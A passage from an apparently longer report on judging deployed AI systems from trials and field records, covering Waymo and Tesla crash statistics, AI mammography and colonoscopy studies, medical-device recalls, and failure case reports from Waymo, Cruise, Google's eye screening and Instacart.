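The crash records of driverless cars and human drivers are hard to compare because the two differ in the routes, hours and weather they drive in. In principle, a ride-hailing app could balance these conditions by assigning each request at random to a driverless car or a human driver.

Deaths are too rare for a randomised trial to compare the death rates of autonomous cars and human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take about 11 billion miles to show that autonomous cars have a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, but they treated the human rate as known. A trial that had to measure both rates would need about 25 billion miles in each group to meet the same statistical standard. Injuries are more common, so a trial could compare injury rates with far less driving. At the human injury rate Kalra and Paddock used,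 it would need about 360 million miles per group to show a 20% reduction and about 15 million to show an 80% reduction. A large fleet could drive that far, so the distance required can't be the only reason no such trial exists.

A randomised trial of driverless cars also faces practical obstacles. A driverless-car company usually has no human drivers for the comparison group. Human drivers who know that they are in a trial may drive more carefully than usual. Driverless cars record every scrape, while people leave many minor collisions unreported, so both groups would need the same sensors. Pedestrians and cyclists would be part of the experiment without having agreed to it, although an ordinary launch also involves them without their agreement. The company would have to stop updating its software during the trial or accept that the result applies to a mixture of versions. It has little reason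 to volunteer while it can operate without a trial. Companies instead compare their cars' crash records with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. These comparisons are observational, so they have to account for all the differences that randomisation would have removed.

### Rare conditions and later years

A trial estimates an average effect over the cases it included. Suppose 1% of the women in MASAI had some feature that made the software unreliable. The AI group would contain about 530 of them, with about three cancers. If radiologists relied on the software and missed all three, the number of cancers found would fall by less than 1%. Studying as many of these women as MASAI studied in total would require either a trial restricted to them or a general trial a hundred times as large, with more than ten million participants.

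An average gain in stock management can also include large losses on some products. If 1% of Amazon's products lost half their reward under the new policy and the others gained 3.5%, the average would still be a gain of about 3%. If a trial reported only that average, readers could not tell whether the losing products were phone cases or medicines.

Trials also go out of date quickly because the software is updated. MASAI tested version 1.7 of its software, which *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers the share hardly changed, at 44.5% against 45.0%. The newer version looks better, but no randomised trial has tested it. In MASAI's procedure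 the top score determines which mammograms get a second reader, so an update can also change the radiologists' work.

Alibaba's network changes even faster. The company retrains it every month and a half, so the version that passed the July 2024 pilot has long since been replaced. The people who use AI change too. After five years of working with it, a radiologist may have learned when to distrust it, or may have lost practice at spotting what it misses. MASAI enrolled women for 20 months, which is too short to show which of these happens.

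## Long-term observation of systems in use

Trials end after a year or two, but records from ordinary use keep growing, so they can cover later software versions, rare conditions and far more cases. Because these cases are not randomly assigned, investigators have to construct a comparison group, and most disputes about the results are about how they did so. Driving has the best records of the three sectors. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, and Waymo also publishes its mileage.

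### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company's safety data page compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% range) |
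|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges cover only chance variation in Waymo's count and exclude any error in the human benchmark rate.

Results for single cities are much less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so an equally safe fleet would have a 15% chance of having none.

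The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts, and two involving no other vehicle, compared with 72. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with a predicted 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

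Waymo starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then weights each part of a city by how much Waymo's cars drive there, because crashes are more frequent in dense districts.

NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to compensate. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those two comparisons.

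Minor crashes are the hardest to compare between driverless cars and human drivers. In 41% of the collisions with vehicles or objects that Waymo reported to NHTSA, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Few people would call the police about such a collision. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which is reasonable but also produces larger reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's study of its first 7.1 million driverless miles found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

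Crash rates also depend on the unit counted, because a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless-car company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would make its fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

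The data page does not adjust for the time of day, but Waymo's latest peer-reviewed study does. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues added hourly traffic data to the benchmark for 127 million miles driven up to September 2025. Between midnight and 4 a.m. on weekends, human crash rates were 2.7 to 6.2 times the overall average. The study found that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark (95% range 77–88%), 86% fewer airbag crashes (80–93%) and 90% fewer serious or fatal crashes (78–100%).

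### What the record shows about deaths

Waymo includes deaths in its count of serious crashes but does not report them separately, because it has driven too few miles for a meaningful comparison. RAND calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive at least 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers, and Waymo has driven slightly less than that.

The benchmark is also less certain for deaths. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) found that human drivers' fatal crash rate on surface streets was 8.4 times as high in Memphis as in Boston. A national average would be about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's.

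Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This controlled test has the weaknesses of any simulator and covers only crashes that human drivers had, so it can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

The fall in serious injuries is better evidence. Speed and drunkenness contribute to both serious injuries and deaths, so a fleet that avoids nearly all serious injuries probably avoids many deaths too. But the ratio of deaths to serious injuries could be different for driverless cars, and three serious crashes are far too few to estimate it.

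### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's employees wrote the main studies and chose the methods, but journals have reviewed those methods. Anyone can download the crash list, the mileage and the benchmark and repeat the calculation, although the mileage figures come from Waymo.

In the cities where it operates, Waymo drives more than the average person in dense districts and late at night. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that human drivers with the same pattern of places and hours would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average local driver. Even if the higher factor were removed from the human benchmark, the 82% reduction would still be about 69%. Some critics suspect that the cars drive where driving is easy, and Quartz (2026) reports the criticism that they use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. This criticism is a stronger reason to limit where the result applies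 than to doubt it within these cities, because none of the five areas has much snow and the comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little.

In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that many of the miles come from software versions no longer in use. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent because its fleet has grown so fast, and about half of them do date from after September 2025. The company's previous update (Waymo, 2026) covered 220 million miles up to March. Subtracting it from the newer figures leaves about 28 injury crashes for April to June, against a benchmark of about 160. This is again a reduction of around 80%, so there is no sign that recent versions are worse on average.

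The human benchmark for Waymo's cars includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, and 53% of the injury crashes that Waymo estimates it avoided would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. This benchmark is right for a city that wants to know how Waymo affects its roads, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver needs a different one, and Waymo says no public data exist to build it. Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who wrote that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is safer than "an equivalent one driven by a human".

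The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's liability claims over 25 million miles with those for human drivers of recent car models, which have better safety equipment. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury. The human drivers still included drunk drivers, but old cars in the benchmark are unlikely to explain much of the gap. Claims depend partly on who was to blame, so they don't measure the same thing as crash counts.

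Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, so the airbag figures are a good check on this effect. The reduction in airbag deployments is just as large as the reduction in injuries.

### An independent analysis

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison. The IIHS has some connection to Waymo, whose data page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading of research partners, but insurers have good reason to want accurate crash rates.

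IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a review of federal crash reports from all operators for 2021 to 2024. Researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't crashes, then read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They judged that 22% would have been reported. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver, over about 50 million miles.

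Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. Allowing for chance variation in the 64 Waymo crashes, the reduction is roughly 60–76%. The researchers' judgements about which crashes to count add uncertainty in both directions. If they were too lenient, they left out Waymo crashes that belonged in the count and overstated the reduction. Many people also don't report crashes that they should, which makes the human rate too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

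For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's figure. The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures measure different outcomes, which explains part of the gap. Waymo's weighting by district probably explains some of it too, and reporting habits differ between cities. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the sample was small. The results for individual cities depend more on the method than the overall result does.

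*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) also helps to explain the rear-end crashes. It found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often. A careful driver has less control over the car behind than over their own. The researchers warn that reading every crash description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

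### What other operators publish

According to IIHS, no other American operator voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. IIHS researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and ten involving cars from Amazon's Zoox, but without mileage they could not calculate a crash rate for either company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage. This comparison can show that a relatively small share of a fleet's crashes happen at intersections, but it cannot show how often the fleet crashes, because the mix would stay the same if every type of crash became twice as frequent.

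The crash rate of Tesla's robotaxi service, which started in Austin in June 2025, is uncertain because there is no official mileage. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes by mid-January 2026 over an estimated 800,000 miles, or about one every 57,000 miles. It compared this with Tesla's figure of one minor collision every 229,000 miles for human drivers and NHTSA's figure of one crash every 500,000 miles. The robotaxis crashed about four times as often as people by Tesla's figure and more than eight times as often by NHTSA's.

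The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because companies have to report scrapes that people ignore. If 22% of Tesla's 14 crashes were police-reportable, as IIHS found for other operators, about three would count. That is one crash every 260,000 miles, about the same as the first human figure and twice the rate of the second. Three crashes are too few to show whether Tesla's cars crash more often than human drivers. A human safety monitor was also on board for most of these miles and may have prevented some crashes.

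*Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the federal data for mid-June to mid-July 2026 list two incidents, and that in both a human driver hit a stationary Tesla. Without the month's mileage, this is weak evidence of improvement. Tesla publishes collision rates for privately owned cars whose owners supervise its driving software, but those rates measure the driver and the software together. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) said the company's data on that software had "serious statistical problems".

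### AI in routine breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, the largest observational study of diagnostic AI in routine work. PRAIM covered 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose to use AI software. The software marked clearly normal images and raised an alert when the radiologist cleared an image it had classified as highly suspicious.

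With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women for further tests when using AI, though this difference could be due to chance.

The main confounder is that radiologists chose whether to use the software for each woman. Those who liked it may have been better or more careful readers. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for who read each image and for the software's own assessment of it, but could not adjust for reasons that nobody recorded. Some of the researchers also worked for the company that sells the software. The result is more credible because the randomised MASAI trial in Sweden also found an increase in cancer detection, of 29%. PRAIM adds evidence that the benefit isn't limited to a few enthusiastic hospitals in one region. It had no data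 on interval cancers, so it cannot show how many of the extra cancers were dangerous.

*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared about 60,000 women screened in the Copenhagen region in the year before it began using AI with a similar number screened in the year after. The share of women found to have cancer rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. Individual radiologists' preferences matter less in this design because the whole region switched. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes between the two years, such as different staff or different women attending.

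### Accuracy after upgrades and over the years

These screening studies report one average for the whole period. In a Scottish study, *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) instead followed one commercial model's output through a change of equipment. They ran the model on three years of stored mammograms from one regional programme. At the preset threshold, it would have recalled 48% of women, while the programme's radiologists had recalled 5%. A threshold chosen for the site reduced the model's recall rate to 13%.

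Partway through the study, the programme upgraded the software on its mammography machines, and the model's recall rate roughly tripled. The model and the machines' hardware had not changed, and a different mix of women is unlikely to explain such a large increase. The researchers needed a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software. Because they used stored images, no patient was recalled unnecessarily, but a clinic using the model live would have had to notice the problem itself.

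Gradual changes in a model's performance are harder to see. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) reports on several models, including a neural network, that were built on hospital admissions of American veterans and checked over the following nine years. The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated that risk. A hospital that tracked only the ranking would have missed the drift. The neural network drifted less than the standard statistical models, though it was small by today's standards and used patient records instead of images. Doctors diagnose kidney injury partly from blood tests, so a change in how often they order those tests could look like a change in how common the injury is.

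### Recalls and adverse-event reports

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices authorised in the United States up to November 2024. Sixty of them, about 6%, had a total of 182 recalls. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

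These figures can't be converted into failure rates, because nobody publishes how many scans each device has read. A recall can also be a sign of good monitoring, since a company that never checks its product is unlikely to find faults. The 94% of devices without a recall therefore include both reliable devices and devices that nobody has examined closely.

Adverse-event reports give more detail about causes. Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration in *More than algorithms*. Problems with input data, such as poor images, contributed to 82% of the events. Mistakes in using the devices made up only 7% but were about four times as likely to cause harm. Such reports overrepresent visible problems, such as an image that won't load. A doctor who agrees with a network that has missed a tumour has no reason to file a report.

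### Doctors' skills after they start using AI

Long-term use can also change the people who work with a network. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres. The centres introduced software to support colonoscopies, but doctors still did some without it. The researchers compared how often experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

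| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

The drop of six percentage points in unassisted examinations has a 95% range of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less attentive without it.

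Workload is a serious alternative explanation, since the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that the researchers didn't record. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, although randomised trials generally show that such software helps. Lost skill, a heavier workload or healthier patients could each explain this. The study had no comparison centres without AI, which could have separated these explanations, and three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. The result is a good reason to run a longer study with such centres, but it is too weak to show that AI makes doctors worse.

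### What companies disclose about supply chains

Retailers don't have to report bad forecasts the way NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Most public information about retailers' neural networks comes from research papers they chose to release, such as Alibaba's year-on-year comparison and the trials at Amazon and JD.com. Companies have little reason to publish reports of failed deployments, so these papers probably give too favourable a picture of the sector.

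Annual accounts are more complete but much less specific. A listed company has to write down stock that it can no longer sell for what it cost. The write-down combines losses from bad forecasts with losses from cancelled promotions, changes in fashion and managers' decisions to overrule the software. Sales lost during a stockout do not appear in the accounts. Medicines are a partial exception, because the US Food and Drug Administration publishes a list of drug shortages and often gives a reason, such as increased demand or a manufacturing delay. The list does not record who forecast the demand or whether a neural network was involved.

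Outsiders can't calculate how often neural networks that order stock fail, or whether they fail more often than the older methods. This gap matters most for medicines and blood. A hospital group could fill it for its own stock by recording each stockout along with the forecast, the order and any change a planner made.

### How a good average can hide a cluster of failures

Observation covers conditions that no trial would include, but only results broken down by condition show how a system performs in each. If 0.1% of Waymo's miles were in construction zones and its cars had injury crashes there at ten times the average human rate, this would add about ten crashes to the 183. The overall reduction would fall from 82% to 81%, a change well within the margin of error.

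Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones was even less visible in these figures. California barred its driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several had entered a closed work area, though Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. The comparison counts only crashes on surface streets, so it would have excluded these incidents even if the cars had crashed. Hawkins (2026) had already reported safety advocates' complaints that the crash data are incomplete.

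Screening averages can also hide a site where a scanner upgrade has cancelled the benefit of AI. To find such a site, someone has to record which scanner and software version produced each image and compare the results. For cars, the equivalent is to count the miles driven past roadworks and the times a car enters a closed lane, including those that end without a collision.

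## Case reports of failures after conditions changed

Waymo's trouble in freeway construction zones does not show up in its crash statistics, so outsiders learn about failures like these from accounts of single incidents. The most detailed accounts are independent investigations and recall reports. In a recall report, the manufacturer has to tell the regulator what went wrong, when it found out and what it did about it. Recalling a driverless fleet usually means updating the cars' software or no longer using them in certain places. A recall report is the company's own account and often covers the cause in a sentence or two, so outsiders have to infer much of the rest.

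### Waymo and closed freeways

Road crews close freeway lanes and ramps for a night or a weekend, putting workers and machinery where cars could drive on every earlier trip. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described how its cars entered such closures in spring 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars drove between the cones marking a lane closure and into lanes with active construction. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, who said his car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

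Waymo attributed the defect to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. More training images might fix a failure to recognise cones, but they wouldn't help a car that detected the cones and drove between them to avoid something else. Waymo didn't break down the 13 entries by cause or identify the components at fault. Its cars use neural networks to interpret sensor data and predict what others will do, so a network probably contributed, but that is an inference.

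In Phoenix, maps and procedures probably contributed too, because planned closures can be mapped before any car reaches them, and Waymo's remedy included a better way of identifying them.

The recall report doesn't explain why earlier testing missed the problem. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo prepares for new areas with closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads. Such road tests include few closures, because closures are rare, and their layouts vary a lot. Waymo's separate onboard check evidently didn't stop the cars either. Perhaps the check relied on the same picture of the road, which showed the closed lane as open, and so failed along with the driving system.

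Waymo noticed the Phoenix entries quickly. Its Field Safety Committee started reviewing them on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the company had made some operational changes. Those changes did not prevent the Bay Area entries a month later, and on 19 May the committee restricted freeway driving again. Nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

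On 8 June Waymo decided to recall the 3,871 cars with its fifth-generation system that were capable of driverless freeway travel. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It carried out the update from 16 to 29 June, and its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) dates the return to late July, possibly because Waymo reopened the service in stages.

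**Waymo cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn.** Waymo's next recall report lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out two events from the end of that period. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). The next day, highway patrol officers on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which police cars hold back all the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass them, briefly using the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it. Another driver's video of the encounter spread widely.

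Also on 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars drove into coned-off lanes.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways. It called the operation "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the cars had continued to enter closed lanes despite the corrective actions after 18 May. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets. To return to California freeways, it must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". Again, there were no collisions or injuries in the closed lanes.

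On 19 November Waymo filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars, across both its fifth- and sixth-generation systems. At the end of the month it still had no software remedy, so the cars stayed off freeways.

It is hard to tell how badly the June remedy failed. Waymo reported nearly as many entries in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November (11) as in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May (13). Its fleet and service area were growing, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rate fell without the number of freeway miles driven in each period. The update may have worked on closures like those in the spring and failed on others. The DMV had good grounds for the ban whether or not the rate fell, because a crew standing behind cones is at risk from each entry, however many miles the fleet drives between entries.

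At least 15 of the 24 entries that Waymo reported happened on three days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars running the same software can all make the same mistake at the same cones, and the company may have only minutes after the first entry to divert the next car.

### An officer hidden from view

Waymo's other recall of 19 November concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that, in the incident behind the recall, a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The software probably stopped applying the instruction once the officer was out of sight, whereas a person would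 have remembered it.

Testing on individual images would not reveal this fault, because the software may recognise the officer correctly in every image that shows one. Testers would need a sequence of images, such as one in which a truck passes between the car and the officer. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, two weeks before it filed the recall, so unlike the freeway fault, this one already had a remedy when the public heard of it.

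### School buses: a failure after an update

In another Waymo case, the change was in the software rather than the roads. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping or slowing for such buses.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes the failure to the interaction between a new software release and an existing feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The release, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and the existing feature then made the car move. Waymo doesn't say how it had tested the release. A test of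 the predictions alone could easily have missed the problem, because the dangerous behaviour arose from how the existing feature used them.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and continued before the bus had retracted its arm. In October engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. They sent a correction to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

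The school district in Austin, Texas, was not convinced by the correction. Its letter, quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, described a car that passed a stopped bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, "while the student was still in the road". St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that the district had recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six.

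A year later, the regulator was still unsure that the correction had worked. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. This is some evidence of improvement, but much of that period was summer holiday, and violations are cited only if a camera or an officer records them.

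### Flooded roads and a power cut

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the system detected water that the car might be unable to cross and slowed down, but kept going. Slowing down is a sensible response to a puddle and may have worked well in ordinary rain, but cameras and lidar can see the surface of water more easily than its depth. Waymo doesn't say whether it had tested the system on deeper water.

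The same day, Waymo used weather information and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that might flood, in effect narrowing their operational design domain while it worked on a permanent remedy. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 cars. Carscoops' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Brain Can’t Spot A Closed Freeway* adds that Waymo paused service in several cities during 2026 after repeated encounters with floods, and that one car was stranded in Atlanta for almost an hour.

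On 20 December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to about 130,000 customers and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars correctly treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 such intersections that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. When many requests arrived at once, staff responded late, and cars stood still in the road and added to the congestion.

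Waymo said it had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was new. Staff could easily have handled a few requests a day, so any test with a handful of cars would have gone smoothly. During the outage, a large part of the fleet requested confirmation at the same time, much like the example of 1,000 cars stuck because of one faulty map update. Waymo suspended the service and later began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they would need fewer confirmations. The weakness was in the confirmation procedure, and the networks seem to have recognized the dark traffic lights correctly.

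### Cruise's crash in October 2023

The most serious case predates these and involved another company, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

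Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the crash from the car's data. They found that the system had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car then pulled out of traffic, its normal response to a minor side impact and usually the safer choice. The system had also lost track of the woman, although her legs were still in view of one of the cameras. Both the perception system and the fallback that depended on it were therefore partly at fault. An attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have got out to look.

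Cruise was unlikely to find this failure in road tests. In its recall report, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its fleet had driven only about five million miles without a driver. Cruise could have tested the situation in simulation, but only if someone had thought to include it.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. Regulators learned of it more slowly because Cruise left it out of its first written report to NHTSA and did not make it clear in meetings with officials. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November the company recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a collision. It later admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi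 business in December 2024. The software caused the dragging, but the staff's incomplete disclosure did much of the damage to the company.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's network for detecting diabetic retinopathy had performed about as well as specialists on stored photographs. When clinics in Thailand began using it, nurses often took the photographs in much worse conditions. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed its use at 11 clinics and reported the results in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*.

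The camera works best in a dark room, because the pupil is then wider. Only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. Elsewhere, nurses photographed patients with the lights on, in rooms they also needed for other work. The system rejected images below a strict quality threshold, and in the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images. This frustrated nurses, who could see that some of the rejected images were readable. Slow internet connections caused further delays, because each image had to go to a server for analysis.

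Rejecting a poor image is a sensible fallback because the alternative is to guess. But under the original procedure, a patient with an unreadable image had to see a specialist, often at a distant hospital. Many of these patients probably had healthy eyes. The known harms were therefore wasted time and travel, and some nurses' reluctance to recruit patients for the study. The researchers did not report that anyone lost sight because of the system.

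The earlier tests measured accuracy on existing photographs, so they could not measure how often a nurse would fail to get a usable photograph or what the patient would then have to do. Beede and colleagues found this out by watching and interviewing people. The team then changed the procedure so that eye specialists would review unreadable images along with the patient's records before deciding on a referral.

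The network itself performed well in a later study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites, where it flagged 91% of patients with sight-threatening disease and cleared 95% of the others (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022). The early problems came mostly from lighting, connections and the referral rule, and retraining on good photographs would not have removed them.

### Recent reports about diagnostic software

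Public accounts of more recent diagnostic failures are much less detailed. In February 2026, for example, Reuters described a report that the US Food and Drug Administration had received in June 2025 about Sonio Detect, software that labels structures in prenatal ultrasound images. The person who filed the report complained that the software mislabeled parts of the fetus, and mentioned no injury. Samsung Medison, the manufacturer's parent company, denied that the report showed a safety problem.

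This documented complaint establishes very little. It doesn't identify the ultrasound machine or how the images differed from those in the developer's tests, so a reader can't tell whether conditions had changed. The agency does not verify such reports before publishing them.

The same investigation found at least 16 reports that AI-assisted heart monitors from Medtronic had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed the reports and concluded that its device had missed only one event, with no harm to any patient. The company may well be right, since users can misunderstand the display, but it has an interest in the outcome, and outsiders don't have the heart recordings that would settle the question.

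### Instacart's empty shelves

Instacart, an American company that delivers groceries from shops it doesn't own, uses a model to predict whether each item is on the shelf, so that its app can avoid offering items that have run out. In mid-March 2020, panic buying emptied shelves faster than the model predicted. Vanian (2020) reports in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* that the company's measure of how many items its order pickers found fell from 93% to 61%. If this is the share of ordered items found, the average number missing from a 20-item order rose from 1.4 to 7.8.

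This was concept drift, and no test on earlier orders could have included such a month. Instacart noticed quickly because its shoppers record every item they can't find. Most customers lost only time and some groceries, but a missing item mattered more to people who couldn't safely go to a shop.

The engineers retrained the availability model on up to ten days of history instead of several weeks. A shorter history lets a model adapt faster but contains fewer observations of rarely bought items, which makes predictions for those items noisier. The trade-off was probably worthwhile in a month when the availability of even toilet paper was hard to predict.

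Instacart's model was probably not a deep network, because the company's engineers have described availability models built from many decision trees, a common method for data in tables. The case is still relevant to deep networks, since any model trained on past orders would have learned from the same misleading history.

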